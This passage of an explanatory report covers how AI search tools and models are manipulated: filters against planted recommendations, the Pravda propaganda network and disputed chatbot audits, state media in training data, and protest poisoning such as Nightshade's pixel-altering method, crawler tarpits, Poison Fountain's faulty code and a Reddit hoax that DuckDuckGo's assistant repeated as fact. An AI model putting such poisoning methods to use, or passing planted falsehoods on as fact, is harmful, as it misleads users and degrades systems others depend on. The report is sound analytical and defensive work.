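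The reports hardly got worse by the study's own measures. An automated judge scored them 4.26 out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and depth, down from 4.30. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers still conclude that blocking degrades the answers. They argue that their measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and can't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. They may be right, since somebody trying to cancel a contract may learn more from a frustrated customer than from the company's help page. But the experiment didn't measure that loss, and for many questions a small drop in quality might be worth accepting to block the attack.

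A more serious weakness of blocking is that it covers only the platforms on the list. It would not have stopped Germain's article, which was on his own website, or the false phone numbers on university and government pages.

A finer filter would check each piece of text before the agent uses it. One common method flags improbable text, as measured by its perplexity, and works against attacks that use garbled strings. But the planted recommendations were more fluent than genuine comments, so this filter would have removed real people's posts and kept the advertising. Reversing it to flag fluent text would help only a little, and would also penalise people who write well. Given one planted extract and one genuine one, the three reversed detectors would have picked out the planted one about 62 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

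A language model could judge each extract instead. The researchers calculated how many extra model calls this would take but did not report how well it would work. Checking only user-generated content would increase an agent's language model calls by 7 to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33 to 61%. A strict judge would also discard honest comments that praise a brand, which are often what the user was looking for.

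The third option is to check the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The scores averaged 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic. They conclude that a manipulated report doesn't stand out. That seems right for a check of overall similarity, because one added sentence barely changes a report. However, the clean pairs answered different questions, or different wordings of the same question, which probably made them less alike. It would have been fairer to compare clean reports on the same question with the same wording.

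None of these checks verifies that the recommended company exists. Claude Fable 5 seems to have done something like this in Fractl's test, and a developer could require an agent to find independent evidence that a business exists before recommending it. This would disadvantage new and small businesses, which may have little written about them. Fractl found that 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the top five in their industry, so a strict rule could remove many legitimate suggestions. A determined fraudster could also create several sources that appear to confirm one another, as the people behind Dark Sourcery already do.

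Phone numbers should be much easier to protect than recommendations. A company's own website is the authority on its number, so an AI search tool could take contact details only from that site and give none if it can't find them there. The tool would need a reliable record of which website belongs to which company, and customers of small firms would sometimes get no answer. Little else would be lost, because a phone number, unlike a recommendation, doesn't require a range of opinions.

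## Propaganda websites and the dispute over their effect on chatbots

Governments and their supporters also want to influence AI answers, and some of them can publish far more text than a supplement seller or a fraudster. The best-known example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Some researchers believe its operators are engaged in LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with propaganda to influence what language models say. Nobody seriously doubts that the network publishes a huge amount of text, but people disagree about how often that text changes a chatbot's answer, and why.

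### Millions of articles, few readers

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*. Its sites do no original reporting and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network had 150 domains by early 2025. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes the usual figure for its output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, to the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation.

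In 2026 the German public broadcaster NDR examined the network's German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years. About 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to the Czech news portal Centrum.cz. Some were Russian state media channels, and others were obscure ones with names like "Lame Duck". The articles included invented events, faked photographs and translation errors. In June 2026 the site published about 100 articles a day, compared with an average of roughly 730 over the three years, so the totals from 2024 may overstate the network's current output.

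According to ITC.ua, VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the network. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer who previously worked for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government.

Few people seem to read the sites. NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that one of them averaged only 955 visitors a month, and Centrum.cz claims that no human has ever read most of the articles. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at NDR, concluded that the German site's articles were written mainly for chatbots, and NewsGuard reached a similar conclusion about the whole network.

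That conclusion is reasonable but still an inference. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots can hardly have been its original purpose. Copying and translating posts automatically is cheap, and Shevchenko, who has a background in search engine optimisation, may have wanted to fill search results. He may also have wanted impressive totals to show whoever was paying. The operators could have started targeting chatbots later.

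The clearest statements of intent come from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016. He complained at a roundtable that AI models had a Western bias. "We need to train it from the Russian perspective," he said, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Wannenmacher reported in *Dougan-Leak* (November 2026) that leaked files show Dougan's plans for pro-Russian content and AI. His link to the Pravda network is less certain. EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russians who advise Western governments, thinks he is probably partly responsible for the network's influence on AI systems, Centrum.cz reports.

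### One answer in three, or one in twenty?

In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. The audit used 15 claims that the network had spread since 2022. The exact percentages fit 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which would mean three questions per claim for each chatbot. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles.

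Seven weeks later, an academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), reported a very different result. From both Manchester and Bern, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question in four separate sessions per city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from Microsoft's Copilot. Google's Gemini was the most likely to support a false claim, at 13.5%.

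Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used the link to support the false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and about a third presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports". Only one answer clearly identified the site itself as a source of disinformation.

In NDR's own test, chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 answers. Centrum.cz, which reports this result, doesn't name the chatbots or give the questions. The site also describes a 2025 audit by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who asked six chatbots seven questions about well-known Russian narratives.

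Two audits from July 2026 looked beyond the Pravda network. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster and NewsGuard tested chatbots on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. The organisation is under US and EU sanctions, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

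| Audit | Chatbots or models | Languages | Questions | Web search | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude | Probably English | 15 false claims, apparently three questions each | On for at least the seven that cited Pravda | Repeated, debunked or no clear answer | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | English | 13, mostly on obscure claims | On | Supported the claim or not; cited Pravda or not | 5% supported it, 8% cited Pravda |
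| Samokhodskyi, 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Yandex's Alice | English, Ukrainian, Russian | 7 on well-known narratives | Not reported | Accurate, "both sides", propaganda or refusal | Western chatbots 86–95% accurate |
| NDR, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | 30, wording not reported | Not reported | Cited Pravda or not | 2 of 30 cited Pravda |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | English | 30, half neutral and half leading | On | Debunked only if the opening, the analysis and the conclusion were all right | About 75% debunked |
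| Demos, July 2026 | Grok 4.20, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and a Claude model | English, French, German | Prompts on 50 claims from ten articles | Not reported, but answers cited web articles | Served propaganda, left out the source's status, or rejected the claim | 16.6%, 30.9% and 52% |

The results in the last column measure different things, so they don't form a trend. NDR, for instance, counted citations, but a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or repeat a false claim without citing anything. The two NewsGuard tests are the most comparable. The share of answers that failed to debunk the claim was about 52% in 2025 and 25% in 2026. Chatbots may well have improved, but the claims and questions had also changed.

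Some of the percentages also rest on very few answers. Samokhodskyi's finding that Alice supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers refers to six answers out of seven. In English, Alice refused to answer just as often. In one case, it produced an accurate answer about the massacre in Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. That looks like a restriction built in by Yandex, the Russian company behind Alice, rather than an effect of web pages.

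### How the questions change the answer

Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question, and each question produced 32 answers. The citations of Pravda sites divide up like this:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five written to match obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

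With the same chatbots on the same day, the researchers would have found no citations if they had asked only about widely debunked claims, and a citation rate of 12.5% if they had asked only about obscure stories. An auditor can therefore get a high or a low figure by choosing the subjects.

The wording of a question can also affect whether a chatbot answers correctly. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each claim, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one that assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. But leading questions generally make mistakes more likely, because the chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly.

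Still, the choice of subjects can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false answers in the academic study came from the five questions taken from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would be 21/160, or 13%, far below NewsGuard's figure. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the wording, the six extra chatbots, the scoring, or changes that companies made after NewsGuard's report.

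Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, relying on obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and confusing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to judge, because NewsGuard's results do have a separate category for debunking. The disagreement is presumably about answers that partly repeated a claim and partly debunked it, which outsiders can't check without the scoring rules.

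NewsGuard's approach can also be defended. People who have just seen a false story online are likely to ask about it, and they may well assume it is true. An audit of neutral questions about famous hoaxes would miss such questions. The 2026 test also addressed some of the criticism, since NPR published its scoring rules and half of the questions were neutral. The rules were strict. When Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, NPR did not count the answer as a debunking.

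Google objected that the questions in that test are rare and not typical of how people use its products. Alyukov and colleagues also think ordinary users are unlikely to come across Kremlin disinformation in chatbots. They are probably right, but neither they nor Google offered figures on what people ask. A rate of 5 or 33% on an auditor's questions is very weak evidence of how many people have received a false answer.

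NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search, which people who don't ask a chatbot will probably use instead. Chatbots left the false claim unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The comparison favored search engines, because a search counted as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most claims, but Microsoft's Bing summaries failed more often than not.

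### Missing information or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the errors they did find to data voids rather than grooming. A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. If grooming worked, they argue, Pravda sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only in answers about details that the mainstream press had not covered. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find no better sources.

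Other evidence supports this. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The Demos results are also consistent with this. An OpenAI model cited the fake human rights group's article as evidence for one of the claims, that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Few serious news organisations are likely to have published anything on that subject.

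But a data void and manipulation can occur together. Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking, described in the previous section, deliberately filled a data void. Someone who invents a story creates a subject with no reliable coverage, at least until a fact-checker notices it.

The researchers anticipated this objection. They accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates everything from its sources whether or not the Western press has covered the same events. This is a fair point about the operators' intentions but a less convincing one about the effect, because a network that copies everything will fill many voids without aiming at any of them. The paper's title, which attributes the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", is therefore stronger than its evidence. The researchers call the study preliminary.

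The study also provides little evidence about training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from other websites, from the model's training, or from the model making things up. The researchers think fabrication is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses.

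### State media in the training text

Researchers know more about official state media than about the Pravda network because governments mostly publish state media openly. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training collections built from Common Crawl, for the websites of known state outlets. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million when articles picked up by more than one crawl are counted only once. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose content the government controls.

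In the English collection, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds alarming, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two gives the share of all English pages that came from controlled outlets:

2013: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14%
2025: 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18%

So controlled outlets' share of the English text rose only slightly. The recent jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting crawlers copy their sites, while most controlled outlets did not. The size of the rise also depends on which year's labels are used. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and Voice of America and other US-funded outlets had just moved from "independent" to "controlled". With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

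State media make up a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets publish more than half of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, but these all come from independent outlets, so a high share isn't always a sign of propaganda. The share is only 1% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese because there is so much other text in those languages.

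Counting by website misses text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for matching text instead. They collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an official study app, then looked for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name.

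Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the figure Li and colleagues got by counting websites. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different collections and different lists of sites, but it suggests that a count of official websites could miss most of the official text.

### Does it change what models say?

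Waight and colleagues first checked whether commercial models had learned the official wording. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and asked it to continue them. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. The phrases must have been in the models' training data, though not necessarily from a government site.

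The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese. Japanese was among the more affected of the other languages because it shares many characters with Chinese.

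This is good evidence that official text can change a model, but the effect is likely to be smaller in practice. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, and the new articles were added at the end of pretraining, without the mass of other text that would normally surround them. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, though less so, which means part of the shift comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind.

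The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language the question had been in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so about 50% of the time. When another language model did the judging, the figure was higher for larger models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

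A similar pattern appeared across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to praise the government in the local language than in English. These first tests ran in 2023 and 2024. Good Authority has since reported the same relationship for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, and Messing, one of the study's authors, found that newer models complete the official Chinese phrases much more often than the older ones.

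The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and state media are one of several possible causes. Censorship also removes critical text, people under an authoritarian government may censor themselves, and developers may do less post-training in smaller languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together. That seems right for China, where they also have the matching text and the training experiment, but for the other countries they have only the correlation.

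The language of a question doesn't fully explain a chatbot's answer, either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured Beijing's position on Taiwan more in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what would be expected from the training text. The paper suggests that the developer may have trained the model to promote official views abroad, but calls this speculative. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared open models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When questioned in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation and the Russian-oriented one was the strongest.

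Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintended. Chinese officials wrote the scripts for newspaper readers, and the models absorbed them along with the rest of their training data. This is more like a model picking up abuse from forums than like data poisoning, even though a government coordinated the text. The worry is that governments now have a reason to influence models on purpose.

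### Training and retrieval are easy to confuse

News reports about the Pravda network often fail to distinguish between retrieval and training. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said that the articles had entered the training data. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has probably found it through search, so the citation is not evidence that the model learned anything from the article during training.

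The NPR test also mostly tested the chatbots' use of search. The claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard questioned the chatbots in mid-July, so many of the claims were probably too new to be in the models' training text.

The 250-document study tested whether planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a unique trigger. It did not test claims about a war that many other pages describe, so it does not show that a propaganda network can easily get its message into a model, although some accounts, including the one in Centrum.cz, cite it as proof. The Pravda network might have more influence through training in languages with little online text, but nobody has measured this.

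Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval directly. They gave four models state media articles to read, then asked who owned each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. In one version, the models received only articles from outlets in the country associated with the question's language. Their answers moved towards that country's claim, and so differed more between languages. The effect was greatest when the articles were in English, the language that governments use to address foreigners.

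In another version, the models received articles from all the countries involved in the dispute. Their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Overall, adding state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for who owns disputed land, and the models tested were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones. The models also received only state media, whereas a search engine would normally return other sources too.

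The best way to tell the two routes apart would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with search on and off. If the false claim appeared only with search on, the developer could fix it by changing the chatbot's sources. If it also appeared with search off, the model would probably need further training.

### Blocklists, sanctions and promises

The Latvian company Tilde used blocklists to keep Russian propaganda out of the training text for TildeOpen. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the lists cover websites that regulators in the EU have banned for spreading propaganda. The paper's description of the filter does not include the names of individual sites, so it is unclear how many Pravda domains the filter caught.

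The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained after the blocklists were applied, so they used software to sort it into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, which must have included honest reporting on the same subjects, some of it by Russian journalists who oppose the war. A model trained on little Russian text about the war may be easier to mislead when it later finds a propaganda article through search, although nobody seems to have tested this.

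If Russian propaganda spreads the way official Chinese text does, blocking websites will also miss most copies, because they will be on sites that no blocklist includes. And because the Pravda network keeps adding domains, any blocklist soon goes out of date.

The EU imposed sanctions on Shevchenko in July 2025, according to Centrum.cz. Sanctions may make it harder for him to pay for services in Europe, but they don't remove articles from a search index. Demos found that all five models it tested cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice favourably, although it was already under sanctions. The Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission is investigating Grok, also covers disinformation from chatbots built into very large platforms and search engines, but nobody is directly liable when a chatbot repeats propaganda.

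AI companies mostly responded to the audits by describing their efforts in general terms. OpenAI told Euronews that it has teams working to disrupt covert influence operations, and pointed out that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. These objections are fair when someone applies the Demos figures to ChatGPT, but developers also build products on raw models. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data and trains its models for safety. None of these statements included figures that would let an outsider judge how well the measures work.

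Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer summarizes results for the questions it had failed on. This protects people who ask those questions, but it doesn't show how Bing will handle new false claims.

Filling data voids, where little reliable information is available, may work better than blocking propaganda websites. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn users when a question leads to a data void, and pass the same warning to any chatbot that uses their results. They also ask AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which could show whether people other than researchers ask the questions that produce propaganda.

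## Poisoning AI systems as a protest

Some people plant false material because they want AI systems to work badly. Unlike fraudsters and propagandists, who need the public to keep trusting chatbots, these protesters would be glad if people stopped relying on them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material.

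### What the protesters object to

Many artists and writers complain that developers trained models on their work without asking or paying, and now sell products that compete with it. When a developer does pay, the money may go to the company that hosts the work rather than the people who made it. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year to train its models on conversations written by the site's users, according to Exame (2026). OpenAI also has a licensing agreement with Reddit, according to Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities*.

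Site owners also complain that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, a file that can ask crawlers to stay away but can't block them. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around such requests. Perplexity disputed this.

Even if all AI companies respect a site's block on their crawlers, they may still get its text by buying it from another company. *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI* (Manic, 2026) reports a claim by The New York Times that Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, copied 30 billion pages and sold them to AI companies.

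Other opponents simply dislike the technology. The anonymous moderator who started the Reddit forum r/PoisonAI told Exame that they did so only because they hated generative AI.

### Pictures that teach the wrong word

The best-studied protest tool is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described in 2023 and released in January 2024. It lets artists alter their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on those pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word.

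An image generator learns from pictures with captions. An encoder, a program that summarises each picture as a list of numbers, describes features such as shapes and textures, and the generator learns which features go with which words. Suppose an artist posts a picture of a dog. Nightshade makes small changes to the pixels until the encoder's numbers resemble those for a picture of a cat. In simplified form, it looks for the change δ that minimises

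distance(F(x + δ), F(a)), with the visible size of δ kept below a limit,

where x is the dog picture, a is a cat picture and F is the encoder. A person still sees a dog and the caption still says "dog", but the generator receives the features of a cat. After enough such pictures, it starts drawing cats when someone asks for a dog.

About 50 altered pictures were enough to make a version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, draw distorted dogs, and with 300 its dogs looked like cats. The researchers report that fewer than 100 could corrupt a chosen word in SDXL, a larger version. A training collection may hold hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small fraction of them illustrate any one word, and an attacker has to outweigh only those. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

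In these tests, the researchers themselves trained one generator from scratch and continued training others on data that included the altered pictures. No published study shows that a commercial image generator got worse because artists used Nightshade, although people downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in its first five days.

In 2025 researchers from Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio found that a developer could undo much of the alteration. Their program, LightShed, was trained on clean and altered versions of the same pictures. It learns what the alteration looks like, estimates it in a new picture and subtracts it. In their tests it recognised pictures altered with Nightshade 99.98% of the time.

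Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't improve the protection on a copy that a crawler has already made, while developers can keep that copy for years and clean it with whatever tool comes out later. Nightshade also has no effect on copies that developers collected before it existed. But cleaning takes effort, and that may be enough for Nightshade's makers, who say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying artists becomes the better option.

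### Traps and a fountain

Crawler traps, also called tarpits, target crawlers that ignore robots.txt. In January 2025, an anonymous developer released one called Nepenthes, after a carnivorous plant. It generates web pages on demand, each full of links to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. The pages load slowly to waste more of the crawler's time. The site owner can fill them with text that sounds like English but has no meaning, using a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in some source text.

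The developer of Nepenthes claimed that most of the major crawlers had fallen into the trap and that OpenAI's had escaped, but this is his report about his own software. Even if a crawler is caught, a model may not learn from the babble it collects, because corpus filters are good at discarding such text. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed nearly all of the gibberish. A trap probably uses some of a crawler operator's time and bandwidth without changing the model. It also uses the site owner's computing power, and the developer warned that a site using Nepenthes would probably disappear from search results, since the trap doesn't distinguish search engines' crawlers from others.

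Cloudflare offered its customers a milder version, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. It leads crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawl rules into a maze of machine-written pages. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to add to the misinformation online. Anything that follows several links into the maze is almost certainly a program, so the company also uses the maze to identify crawlers.

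The organisers of Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, ask website owners to link to a supply of poisoned text so that AI crawlers will collect it. The text is mostly computer code with subtle errors. The organisers say that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they want to damage it. They told The Register, a technology news site, that five people were involved and that some worked at large American AI companies, but The Register couldn't confirm this.

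The organisers were encouraged by the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues, but the poisoned documents in that study only trained models to respond to a unique trigger. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse at programming in general, so its faulty code has to compete with an enormous amount of working code on the same subjects. None of the experiments described earlier suggests that a few hundred documents would be enough for that.

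Subtle errors are harder for a filter to spot than babble is. A developer could run the code to test it, but that is slow and wouldn't catch every mistake. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the fountain's text has entered a training set, and no published test has shown that it makes a model write worse code.

### The forum that killed the president

The subreddit r/PoisonAI, which its moderator founded in January 2026, is the protest with the clearest effect on a public AI product. It used neither special software nor training data. Its members post absurd claims, such as that blue whales are orange or that a brick will grow into a house if you water it, and treat them as fact in the replies. Reports of its size differ, possibly because they counted different things. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported 45,000 subscribers in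 late June, Exame reported 34,000 users on 15 August, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 followers on 19 August.

The members' favourite false story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June 2026. They wrote dozens of posts mourning him. They later added that President Donald Trump had died on 7 June after Vance bit him because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended the bite as a source of superpowers.

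A site called WKNA49 then published the story as news. According to Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*, the site imitates a local newsroom but publishes false and automated content, including several of the forum's other jokes. It isn't clear whether anyone there knew the story was a joke. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) suggests that AI largely runs the site. If so, one automated system may have picked up the story and passed it to another. The site also fooled people at Tom's Guide, which described WKNA49 as an official news channel.

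By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, was presenting both deaths as fact. Futurism, which broke the story, showed it answering the leading question "when did trump die of rabies", which few people would have asked without having seen the joke. AdNews reports that the false answer also appeared when people asked whether the president was dead, which would be more serious. Nobody has published how many people saw the false answer.

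According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited two sources, the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies. The ABC News report didn't mention Trump. The subject was a data void, because no reliable news organisation had any reason to write that the president did not have rabies.

Gândul reports that the AI assistant in Brave's browser also repeated the false claim that Vance had died. Some other AI systems did not repeat it. Forum members complained, in character, about models that said he was alive and called the story of his death satire.

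Forum members later invented a "Dr. Poi Sonai", whose name sounds like "Dr. Poison AI", and wrote an obituary for him. When Exame searched for him in August, Google's AI Overview also correctly identified him as a fictional character and an internet joke. However, it added a good deal of unnecessary detail, and its sources included a website for booking medical appointments. Exame treats the result as a success for the forum because a made-up doctor now had an encyclopedia-style entry, but a reader would at least have learned that he didn't exist.

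DuckDuckGo admitted on its official account that it had fallen for the rabies story. It corrected the answer and promised to update Search Assist to reduce the effect of similar campaigns. Brave was less apologetic, replying that search engines and AI systems are not oracles, that users should check the sources, and that results may reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear. That describes the problem accurately, but an AI summary is attractive mainly because it saves people from checking the sources.

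### The model stayed the same

The evidence in this case points to retrieval poisoning, but several accounts get the mechanism wrong. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, calls it data poisoning, and AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story.

According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. The company doesn't train the underlying models. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five that the company uses, from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. At least three of the five came out in 2025, before the forum existed, so the story can't have been in their training data. DuckDuckGo also fixed the answer quickly, without waiting for anyone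 to retrain a model.

Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, points out that the system found deliberately falsified pages and summarised them, so the model itself may have been working correctly. The error was therefore not a hallucination in the usual sense, where a model makes something up. Ferdinand's assessment is a little generous, because a careful reader would have noticed that the ABC article had nothing to do with Trump and known that other news organisations would have covered the death of a president.

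Ferdinand's other, more useful observation is that AI answers remove the warning signs that usually come with a false claim on a forum, such as an anonymous author, bad writing and silly posts around it. They restate the claim in neat, neutral prose with references. He calls this information laundering. It helps explain why a joke that would fool hardly anyone on Reddit could look like news in a search result.

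None of this shows whether the forum will affect future models, but it probably won't do much. A developer can exclude a forum whose name makes its purpose clear, and the training text will also include the many articles about the hoax. A model that does learn from the forum may mostly learn that its users post nonsense.

### Is it a fair protest?

The best argument for poisoning is that it's a form of self-help, in which people protect their own interests because the law won't, or won't in time. Shan and colleagues present Nightshade this way, as a last defence against crawlers that ignore opt-out requests. An artist who alters her own picture doesn't deceive people who just look at it. The alteration affects only those who train on the picture, and a developer who takes it without asking has a weak claim to complain about its quality.

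The law offers creators some recourse. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without payment. An illustrator whose pictures a crawler copied from a public website therefore has an uncertain claim, and few illustrators could afford years of litigation to test it.

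Even so, poisoned data may not hurt the companies that provoked the protest. A large developer can license clean pictures, use older collections or pay engineers to build a tool like LightShed. A university group or volunteer project often depends on a public collection that someone else assembled, and can't check every item in it. Smaller developers seem likely to suffer more, though no study has measured how the damage is distributed. Being small doesn't give a developer the right to use an artist's work, but the protest may leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

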